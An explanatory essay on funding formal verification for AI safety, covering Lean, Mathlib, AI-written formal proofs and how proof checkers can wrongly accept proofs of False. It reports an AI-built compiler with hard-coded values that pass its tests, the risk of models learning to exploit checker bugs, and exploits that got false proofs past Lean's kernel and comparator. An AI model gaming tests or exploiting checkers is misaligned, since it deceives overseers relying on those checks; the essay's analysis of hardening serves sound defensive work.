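# Funding formal verification infrastructure for AI safety

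## Machine-checked proof and the case for funding it

Formal verification means proving, in a language a computer can check, that a mathematical claim is true or that a program does what its designers require. For decades the work was slow and few people did it. Engineers verified a few chips, aircraft systems and operating-system components, and a small group of mathematicians verified theorems. AI models now write mathematics and software faster than people can read it, and some funders concerned with AI safety have concluded that machines should do more of the checking. They pay for programs that check proofs, shared libraries of formal mathematics, languages for stating requirements, and software that comes with proofs of correctness. ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, has built a programme called Safeguarded AI around the idea. Other funders pay for many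 of the same tools to advance mathematics. People disagree about whether this spending makes AI safer or mostly makes it more capable.

### A very small theorem

A formal proof is a proof in a language so precise that a program can check every step. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. The best known is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013; Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older alternatives. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the standard tutorial, use the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even as a worked example. With the names changed, it looks like this:

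```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The statement runs from the word `theorem` to the next `:=`, and says that if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Everything after that `:=` is the proof. Since m and n are even, there are j and k with m = 2j and n = 2k. The proof gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n, and justifies this by rewriting both sides until they match: m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). `Nat.mul_add` is an earlier theorem that a(b + c) = ab + ac.

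Lean lets users state a theorem without proving it. In a beginner's guide, the Berlin institute ZIB (2024) first enters a version of this theorem with the word `sorry` in place of the proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. The guide then gives a readable six-line proof, followed by a one-line proof that Lean's own search command found and that few people could follow. Both prove the same statement, so a reader who wants to know what was proved has to read the definition and the statement but can skip the proof.

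Readers can skip the proof because of the kernel, the small program inside a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted. The Lean reference manual describes a kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms". Most of Lean is outside the kernel, including the tactics, which are commands such as `rw` that construct pieces of a proof automatically. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but the kernel must still accept the proof it builds. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura says that to trust a result in Lean, you need to trust only the kernel. That is nearly right, but kernels have had soundness bugs, flaws that let a checker accept a proof of something false, and the definitions matter too. If someone had typed `n = k` instead of `n = 2 * k`, every number would count as even and the theorem would still have a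 valid proof. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean, therefore includes the kernel, the axioms and the definitions in the statement.

The same machinery works on software. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do, and Avigad and colleagues see no sharp line between proving a theorem and proving that a program meets its specification. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, had a general-purpose Claude model rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean. The model then proved that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte and at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing with its code returns the original. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura,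 2026) prints the theorem in full. The size limit was an accident of how the AI built its proof, and in the version on Lean's June 2026 slides the caller sets the limit instead. The theorem covers neither speed nor the size of the compressed file, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

A formal library is a reusable collection of formal definitions and proved theorems. Lean's library, Mathlib, has more than 750 contributors. Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* puts it at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026. A proof that imports Mathlib can use its definition of evenness instead of writing a new one, and can cite any of its theorems by name, as the example above cites `Nat.mul_add`.

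### Checkable tasks

Let S be a formal statement, P a candidate proof, and C a checker that takes the pair (S, P) and returns either "accept" or "reject". Proving S is a checkable task if C accepts only when P really does prove S, and if running C costs far less than finding P:

cost of running C on (S, P) ≪ cost of finding P

For a programming task, S is the specification and P contains the program and the proof that it meets S. A rejection shows little about S, since S may have another proof. The definition doesn't depend on where P came from, so an acceptance means the same whether a stranger, a careless student or a hostile AI system supplied it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) makes the related point that once a mathematics paper comes with a formalization, others can build on the result wherever it was published.

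In August 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. The work took eleven days, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof came to 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Finding it took about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates their cost at $300,000, based on the list price of a comparable public model, though Anthropic's own cost was presumably lower. Compiling and checking the whole proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a 96-core machine, which costs well under $100 to rent for that time. On these figures, finding the proof cost thousands of times as much as checking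 it.

Anthropic also ran two outside tools on the result. One confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the one in a short reference file and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The other, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, accepted every declaration. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who leads a separate project to formalize the same theorem, then compiled the code himself. He did not have to referee all 13 million lines and inspected the roughly 100 that were neither definitions nor proofs.

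Andrew Wiles announced the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive human review, a referee's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to close. This was one careful proof by an expert, whereas a German prize for the theorem, opened in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Each needed a reader who could find the mistake.

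AI puts many fields in the position of that prize committee. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, where people write specifications and test scenarios while AI agents write and ship the code. Nobody on the team reviews the code itself. Testing is the usual fallback, but a system that writes code to pass a fixed set of tests may produce code that fails on other inputs. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile real programs, but it also contains hard-coded values that satisfy the test suite and will not generalize. A proof covers every input, so hard-coding values for particular tests would not work. But an AI that cannot cheat the proof checker may still exploit a loose statement of what is to be proved,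 so De Moura's conclusion that a proof "cannot be gamed" is too strong.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes the division of labour as a form of scalable oversight, the term for methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. The person checks the statement, with its definitions and assumptions, and the kernel checks the proof. This greatly reduces the reading people have to do, but some remains. Mathlib has around 3,000 proposed additions waiting, and The Next Web reports that Mathlib's reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated ones because most are of poor quality. A kernel can certify that a theorem is true, but people still have to judge whether it is general enough or worth having in a shared library.

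### What the money buys

Funders build four kinds of thing, and each enlarges the set of checkable tasks in its own way.

- Checkers give a verdict on any formal statement and candidate proof that people can rely on without trusting the proof's author.
- Formal libraries add tasks that use concepts someone has already defined and theorems someone has already proved.
- Specification languages add tasks about programs, protocols and hardware, by giving engineers a way to write down what these must do.
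- Verified toolchains, meaning compilers, libraries and other software tools that come with proofs of correctness, carry a guarantee about source code through to the program that actually runs.

Much of this work is unglamorous engineering, but it can decide whether a task is feasible. To verify a program, software first has to turn the code and its specification into many smaller claims to prove. Lean FRO found that in Lean the time this took grew faster than the length of the program, and built a new framework, SymM, to fix this. On a deliberately simple test problem, the time then grew only in proportion to length. Velvet, a verification tool, had run about three times slower than Dafny, an established competitor, but beat it on 24 of 27 benchmarks after moving to SymM. Lean FRO intends to use SymM in a joint project with the messaging service Signal to verify Signal's encryption protocol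 and the code that implements it. Lean's slides describe that job as too slow and painful without the new framework. These results are preliminary and come from the developers, but they illustrate what an infrastructure grant pays for.

### The argument as a chain

The safety case for this spending has four steps:

1. Money builds tools that would otherwise arrive later or not at all.
2. The tools make more tasks checkable.
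3. AI systems do those tasks, and people use the results only after a checker has accepted them.
4. AI's own work, or the systems around AI, become safer as a result.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven. The claim that tools widen what AI can do under checking seems well supported. Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, an open platform from a Columbia University group that keeps a shared map of which statements remain to be proved. AI's ability to write formal proofs is also hardly in question now. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of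 the Move programming language, in 39,000 lines, in 27 working days with Claude's help, against an estimated five to six months without it.

It is less clear that philanthropic funding is decisive. Lean FRO employs 20 engineers, a small team for software that so much now depends on, and Lean's home page lists Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, among its supporters. But AI companies have their own reasons to pay. Anthropic offers grants for scientific projects, which could include improving Lean or Mathlib. A philanthropic grant makes a large difference only where such companies would not have funded the work.

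Checkers only help if people use them, and this requirement gets less attention than it deserves. Funding can make checking easier, but it doesn't create customers who insist on it. StrongDM's team chose tests and scores rather than proofs for its security software. De Moura observed in February that nobody was formally verifying Anthropic's compiler.

The last step, from checked work to safer AI, can happen in two ways. Proofs can cover AI's output, such as code that arrives with a proof, or the systems that surround AI. Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what, and the same methods could apply to the software that confines an AI agent. Both ways depend on someone being able to state formally what should be proved. Miranda is optimistic about this, and sees no principled reason why even love could not be expressed formally. De Moura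 is more careful, and notes that a specification for an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic", so somebody has to choose the values. The main worries in AI safety, such as a model that deceives its overseers, do not yet have formal statements that most researchers accept.

### The rival claim

Critics can accept the first two steps and still object to the spending. Developers can use a program that checks proofs with little compute to grade a model's output automatically during training. On this view, better tools mainly produce stronger models, and the gains may spread well beyond mathematics. This capability spillover would matter most to people who think AI is already advancing too fast.

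Some of the evidence for this comes from the toolmakers. Lean's June slides include the line "Compact proofs = better training data = better AI provers". In a testimonial on Lean's home page, Google DeepMind credits Lean as key to building AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning. The benefit extends beyond training. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs to check whether it is on the right track when looking for new results. De Moura presents speed as a selling point, with months of testing shrinking to hours, and argues against slowing AI down.

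A defender can answer that the companies would develop these tools anyway. According to de Moura, the model that verified zlib had no special training for theorem proving, so general progress may matter more than any grant. But this reply weakens the safety case along with the objection, since a funder can claim little credit for the good done by tools that would have appeared regardless. The safety case is stronger for work that the companies have less reason to do, and de Moura's candidate is the checker. He argues that a firm selling both an AI and the tool that checks its output has a conflict of interest, so the verification platform must be open source and not controlled by any single vendor.

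## How a proof checker decides, and how it can be wrong

An open checker is worth paying for only if people can rely on its verdicts. A sound checker should never accept a proof of False, which is a proof that a contradiction holds. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Between July and September, researchers working with AI models found several in Lean too. The mistakes differed in kind and arose at different points between the arrival of a proof file and the verdict.

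### From the file to the verdict

When an AI system submits a Lean file, Lean first expands the macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code, and runs the tactics. This produces a proof term, an expression that spells out the whole proof in Lean's underlying logic. In that logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the proof term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a piece of text.

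The most common step in a proof term applies an implication. If h proves that A implies B, and a proves A, then h applied to a proves B:

h : A → B and a : A together give h a : B

The kernel computes the type of `a` itself and compares it with `A`, rejecting the proof if they differ. It checks the whole term this way until it reaches axioms or theorems it has already accepted. The comparison is harder than matching text, because two types also count as equal if unfolding definitions and doing calculations turns one into the other. In the earlier theorem about even numbers, the kernel has to recognize that `IsEven (m + n)` and `∃ k, m + n = 2 * k` are the same statement.

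A checker that misses even one comparison can end up accepting a proof of False. Every statement follows from False, so that checker will then accept a proof of any statement. This is why people looking for soundness bugs usually try to prove False.

After the kernel accepts a theorem, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms the theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians would readily accept. The list also shows whether any lemma the theorem relies on has an unfinished proof, marked `sorry`. But the editor can show a double check mark beside a theorem that relies on such a lemma, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

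Lean stores the proof terms, so a second program can then repeat the kernel's work. Older systems did not need to store proofs. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF introduced the idea of a protected kernel in the 1970s, as Lawrence Paulson describes in *50 years of proof assistants*. Only the kernel could create a theorem, and only by applying rules of inference, so the system could discard the proof afterwards. Keeping proof terms takes space, and a complete export of Mathlib fills 5.9 GB, but it lets people who distrust Lean's kernel use another. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself.

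### Honest and malicious authors

Lean's developers distinguish honest authors, who may make mistakes or write a faulty tactic, from malicious ones, who try to get around the system. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. The check mark and the list of axioms protect well against honest mistakes but much less against malice, because macros and tactics are programs that Lean runs while it builds the file. A malicious program could change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement, or take over the computer. A tool called lean4checker replays stored proofs through the kernel and catches theorems that skipped it, but an attacker could forge the stored files.

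The strongest recommended check is comparator, which Lean FRO built for the AIMO competitions, where AI systems solve mathematical problems. The user writes a trusted file containing the theorem's statement, and the submitter supplies a file with the same statement and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, it works like this:

1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, where their code can read the disk but write to almost none of it.
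2. It exports the proof terms to a text format, again in a sandbox.
3. It confirms that the statement, and every definition behind it, is the same in both files.
4. It rejects the proof if the proof uses an axiom that the user has not permitted.
5. It replays the submitted file through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user switches that on.

This takes the submitter's macros and tactics out of the trusted base. The user must still trust Lean's kernel, comparator, the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware, and their own file with everything it imports. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Replaying the proof cannot show whether the statement in the user's file is the one they meant. The user must not have compiled the submitted file beforehand, since its code could have altered the trusted file. The sandbox also needs an extra command,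 given in comparator's instructions, to block a vulnerability that a later version of Linux will fix.

Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and accept the answer, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation but makes the trusted base larger. The compiler then has to be right, and so does every piece of fast code that replaces a library function. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this shortcut to get a check mark for a very short proof in Lean 4.33.1. The compiled form of a low-level text function gave a different answer from its logical definition, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in the proof's list of axioms, which included a fourth axiom for the compiled calculation. Comparator would reject such a proof if the user permitted only the standard three.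 Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and a second five days after it.

### The bugs of summer 2026

On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), comparator was not affected.

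Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody had refuted this, but the disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, opened Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* with the "sensational news", then explained that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

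On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The forum user skybrian reproduces much of de Moura's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define new types of data by listing the ways to build them, and one definition can be nested inside another. For some nested definitions, the kernel skipped a check on certain arguments. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug worked "even when using comparator", since comparator replays proofs through the same kernel.

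Nanoda did make the missing check. But the older version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

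The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes under kernel soundness. Five fixed soundness problems, including the two from July, and two of those five affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more routes to a proof of False, two in the kernel and one in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three.

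The table shows how the checks fared on six of these flaws. The dates are those of the first stable release with the fix.

| Fix released | Where the flaw was | What caught it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel, reachable only by code in the same process | Comparator | Lean's ordinary build |
| 28 July | Kernel, nested data types | Up-to-date nanoda | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone, older nanoda, lean4lean |
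| 14 September | Kernel, reuse of earlier comparisons | Nanoda and the new lean-inductive-models | Lean's kernel |
| 14 September | Kernel, test for whether a type is a statement | Probably lean4lean | Lean's kernel, nanoda |
| 14 September | Runtime, counting references to objects in memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime | Lean's kernel, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory |
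| 14 September | Compiled text function | List of axioms | Editor's check mark |

### What a second kernel adds

Some check would have caught each of these flaws, which is a good argument for running more than one. A second kernel is worth having because a dishonest author must then find a bug in each, but it adds much less protection than multiplying error probabilities suggests. If two kernels wrongly accepted proofs at random, with independent probabilities p and q, both would accept a given bad proof with probability p × q, which would be tiny. But a dishonest author chooses the proof, and the Collatz file shows that a single proof can exploit bugs in both kernels.

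Kernels can also share mistakes. Nanoda had the same flaw as the official kernel in one of the September cases. Lean4lean missed the July bug because its handling of data types is a port of the official code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". But lean4lean serves a purpose that nanoda doesn't. Carneiro wrote it in Lean, so he can prove theorems about it, and by 2024 he had proved parts of the kernel correct. De Moura stressed that the July bug was a mistake in the code, not in Lean's logic. A full correctness proof would rule out such mistakes, provided the runtime underneath is also correct.

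Another defence is Lean Kernel Arena, a public competition that runs checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Several of the 36 are variants of one another, so they do not provide 36 independent checks.

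A perfect score also mostly shows that a checker handles known mistakes. The arena turns each new bad proof into a test for every checker, but it cannot test for bugs nobody has found yet. It also does not cover attacks on the sandbox or the build. In Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, Breitner described it as a "walled garden" where the only question is whether an exported proof is good or bad.

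### What checking costs

Replaying finished proofs takes little computing time. For all of Mathlib, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 33.7 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory for the official kernel. Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these standardized times from the number of instructions. With times this short, there is little reason to skip a second or third kernel.

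Building the proof from its source files takes far more computation, because Lean has to run all the tactics. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The Next Web reports that, by his measurement, the proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

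Anthropic itself needed a full build because Prove2Me, the platform its agents worked on, compiled each theorem separately and assumed the statements it depended on. A theorem marked "Proved" there had not passed an end-to-end check. The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform and, a day later, built them as a single project that would fail if the final theorem used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Keeping such a build current also takes a lot of work. In Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Fixes to Lean's kernel arrive in new versions of Lean, so a build that isn't updated misses them. Replaying exported proof terms in an up-to-date independent kernel avoids the repairs, but it doesn't protect against a bug in that kernel.

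A hostile author can also write a short proof that takes an enormous calculation to check. For this reason, Lean 4.34.0 prevents the kernel from computing numbers larger than 128 MB. Checking time also depends heavily on how well the kernel is written. On one file of about 111 KB in the arena, the official kernel takes 14 seconds and nano-lean takes about a thousandth of a second.

Even when checking a proof is practical, somebody has to do it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests he recommends, which include compiling the code, on many of these papers. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail.

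### Dishonest authors and small kernels

Critics argue that proof assistants are the wrong tool for untrusted AI because their designers had honest users in mind. People wrote proofs to check their own reasoning, so they had little reason to cheat. That explains why Lean lets a file run arbitrary code as it compiles, and why a kernel might accumulate features that make it faster or more convenient. Several of the bugs in 2026 were in such features, including nested data types and the reuse of earlier comparisons. Lean's guidance only partly accounts for untrusted AI. Its developers class unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, yet recommend comparator only for "high risk scenarios" such as prize competitions. The problem is more serious if a model earns rewards for accepted proofs during training, because it can then learn to exploit bugs.

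A proof checker is unusually well suited to hardening. Comparator reduces the trusted base to a short list of programs, so engineers can concentrate on those. They also have a clear target, because any proof of False is unambiguously a bug. Hulin and Selsam showed that AI models can help search for such bugs. After the September reports, Lean's developers added redundant checks to the kernel, including one on the rules it generates for each new data type, so that a mistake in one place is more likely to be caught in another. Lean FRO has promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

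The reply seems right about where to spend effort, but Lean is not yet hardened against a system that looks for bugs to exploit. OpenAI's models found three new ways to prove False after the August round of fixes, and the public record contains only the bugs that people chose to report. If two current kernels written by different people both accept a proof, that is very strong evidence that the proof is correct when its author is merely careless, but weaker evidence when it comes from a system that has searched both kernels for bugs.

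Readers can sometimes get further evidence from the proof itself. A proof that relies on a bug can skip the relevant mathematics, and the Trail of Bits "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was a few lines long. Buzzard thought it extremely unlikely that Claude's proof depended on a hack, partly because the code plainly builds up the theory the argument needs. That judgement took an expert who already knew how the proof should go. For a new theorem or an unfamiliar program, nobody may be able to make such a judgement.

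## Formal libraries and the cost of stating a problem

Before anyone can check a proof, someone has to state what it should prove, and Lean accepts a statement only if every term in it has a formal definition. The earlier theorem about even numbers needed one line of definition. Concepts in research mathematics often rest on many layers of other concepts, and each layer has to be formalized. Until that is done, nobody can state the theorem in Lean, so a better AI prover or kernel doesn't help. In the 2026 conference talk *Can We Accelerate Formal Mathematics with AI?*, Degenne argues that this still keeps large parts of research mathematics out of reach.

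Some definitions contain proofs. To define a particular group in Lean, a user gives its elements and a way of combining them, then proves that the operation is associative and that every element has an inverse. Someone who only wants to state a theorem may therefore have to prove a good deal first.

### How Mathlib grows

Most people who state a theorem in Lean take their definitions from Mathlib. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 770 contributors in August. Contributors were discussing the two-million-line mark in November 2025, in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, and a comparison Anthropic published with its Fermat proof implies about 2.25 million lines by the end of August 2026. The two counts may not cover the same files, but they suggest the library is growing by a few hundred thousand lines a year.

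Contributors change Mathlib in small pieces. Rothgang advises newcomers to start small and aim for 100 to 200 lines in the medium term. Software compiles the library with the change included, and then people review the change. Anyone may comment, 32 experienced reviewers can recommend a change for acceptance, and 28 maintainers make the final decision.

Since the kernel checks the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions are right, whether the theorems are as general as they could be, and whether others can find and use them. Mathlib, for example, treats a vector space as a special case of a module rather than defining it separately, so theorems about modules apply to vector spaces without a second proof. Mathlib also defines the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0. This makes many theorems easier to state, but a reader who doesn't know the convention could misunderstand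 a theorem that some integral equals 0.

Mathlib's contributors keep one version of each concept, so when they improve a definition, they have to repair every proof that relied on the old one. New versions of Lean require more repairs. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that some design mistakes in Lean became visible only at Mathlib's scale. De Moura promises that 2026 will be the last year with significant changes to the language and its standard library.

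Mathlib therefore grows about as fast as its reviewers can work. Rothgang warns that contributors who submit AI-generated proposals they don't understand risk burning out reviewers, even if they mean well. Contributors must disclose any use of AI and may not use it to write comments.

### Three theorems and what it takes to state them

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of Lean using only whole numbers, addition and powers. Claude also defined modular curves, Néron models and much else for the proof, but none of these appear in the statement. A bad definition of one of these could have wasted effort, but it could not have changed what the finished proof establishes.

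The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is far more expensive. It concerns a smooth shape X that polynomial equations define over the complex numbers. Mathematicians attach to X certain vector spaces, called its cohomology, which roughly describe the holes in X. Each smaller shape Z inside X that polynomial equations also define has a corresponding element cl(Z) in the cohomology, and the function cl is called the cycle class map. A condition from calculus picks out some elements of the cohomology as Hodge classes. The conjecture says that for every Hodge class c there are rational numbers r₁, …, rₙ and shapes Z₁, …, Zₙ inside X such that

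c = r₁·cl(Z₁) + … + rₙ·cl(Zₙ)

To write that line in Lean, one needs formal definitions of X, its cohomology, Hodge classes and cl. Mathlib lacks some of these, including cl. Defining cl is hard because even a shape with sharp points or self-crossings needs a class, and someone has to prove that it has one. On Xena, Buzzard describes a formal statement of the conjecture that was awaiting review in November 2026 for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. It relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A kernel could check an AI system's proof of that statement, but somebody would have to read that code to know whether the proof was of the Hodge conjecture.

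The third case already has a proof. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups lists them:

if G is a finite simple group, then G belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 sporadic groups

The hard part is defining everything on the list. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can write out its multiplication table. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the theorem in an earlier version of Lean. It defines most of the sporadic groups by generators and the equations they satisfy, and it skips the proofs by adding an axiom that proves anything. This was enough to write the theorem down, but a real proof could not use the axiom.

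Axiom Math announced a full proof in October 2026. The company proved a statement from Tau Ceti, a Lean library written entirely by AI. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

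That evidence guards against definitions that leave out a group they should include. If the library's "Monster" were accidentally some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. But a proof could still pass if an entry were so loose that it matched extra groups, because the theorem would then be weaker and easier to prove. To rule this out, someone has to show that each entry matches only the groups it should.

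*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. It does not yet include the Monster. If someone proved that Höhn's groups match Tau Ceti's, that would be evidence that both sets of definitions are correct. This check isn't available for a conjecture without a proof, so people have to judge its definitions by reading them and by proving simpler facts about them.

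### How far the cost has fallen

In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. The best-known large project of that era, formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, a step in the classification, took 15 people six years. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, compares this with a project led from Tsinghua University, in which an AI system formalized the same theorem and three later ones in just over six months. In that article, published in early September, a team member said a formal proof of the whole classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced its proof less than eight weeks later.

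The figures for Axiom's project come from Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) and from the project's site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The figures for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, come from OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison.

| What they formalized | Who did the work | Time |
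|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years |
| Feit–Thompson and three later theorems, 994,000 lines | AI agents and a team of six | 22 January to 2 August 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines | Dozens of Claude agents, with occasional instructions from one researcher | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups, 43.1 million lines | Dozens of AI agents and 31 named people, four of them core contributors | 24 days |
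| Navier–Stokes solution, a 166-page paper | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours, after 88 hours to find the solution |

Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, concludes that the cost of formalization has fallen by four orders of magnitude. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a page of a textbook, which gives 132,800 hours of human work for the OpenAI paper, against the 17 hours the computer system took. This compares one person's working hours with the elapsed time of a system that can do many things at once. Money would be a fairer measure. The estimated $300,000 for the Fermat proof would pay a few mathematicians for a year, and people had expected that project to take years. The cost has therefore fallen by a very large amount, though probably by less than Cook's figure.

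The short times also exclude a lot of earlier human work. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem builds on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from two human-led projects, one of them Buzzard's. Axiom's agents drew on 715 papers and books. The agents had to depart significantly from the published argument in 34 places, and Axiom consulted several of the mathematicians whose work the classification rests on.

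Formalizing smaller results no longer takes a company's budget. According to Anthropic, some of its researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million lines a day, more in two days than Mathlib's contributors have written in the library's whole history, while people's reading speed has not changed. AI can write definitions about as easily as proofs, but the kernel cannot check whether a definition is the right one.

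### Human-reviewed and AI-written libraries

*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by Thequantummilkman, describes Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's "merely true" proposal to send AI-written contributions to a separate library. Tau Ceti puts a similar idea into practice, with support from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Mathematicians write roadmaps for what to formalize and how, AI systems write all the code, and other AI systems review it against human-written rules.

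The case for trusting Mathlib is that experts have read its definitions and statements. According to Tau Ceti's documentation, AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. Its reviewing systems have instructions to look for definitions that miss the intended meaning and theorems that are true only because their conditions can never hold. The organizers expect most of the trust to come later, as people prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. They are also developing tools to help people audit long chains of definitions.

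Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers catch mistakes. During Anthropic's run, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent objected to a lemma that another had already passed, and the second agent rechecked its argument and found the mistake. But a false lemma would have been discovered anyway, since nobody could have proved it. A definition that is consistent but slightly wrong is harder to catch, and the Anthropic run is weak evidence that AI reviewers can do it, because Fermat's statement needed no difficult definitions.

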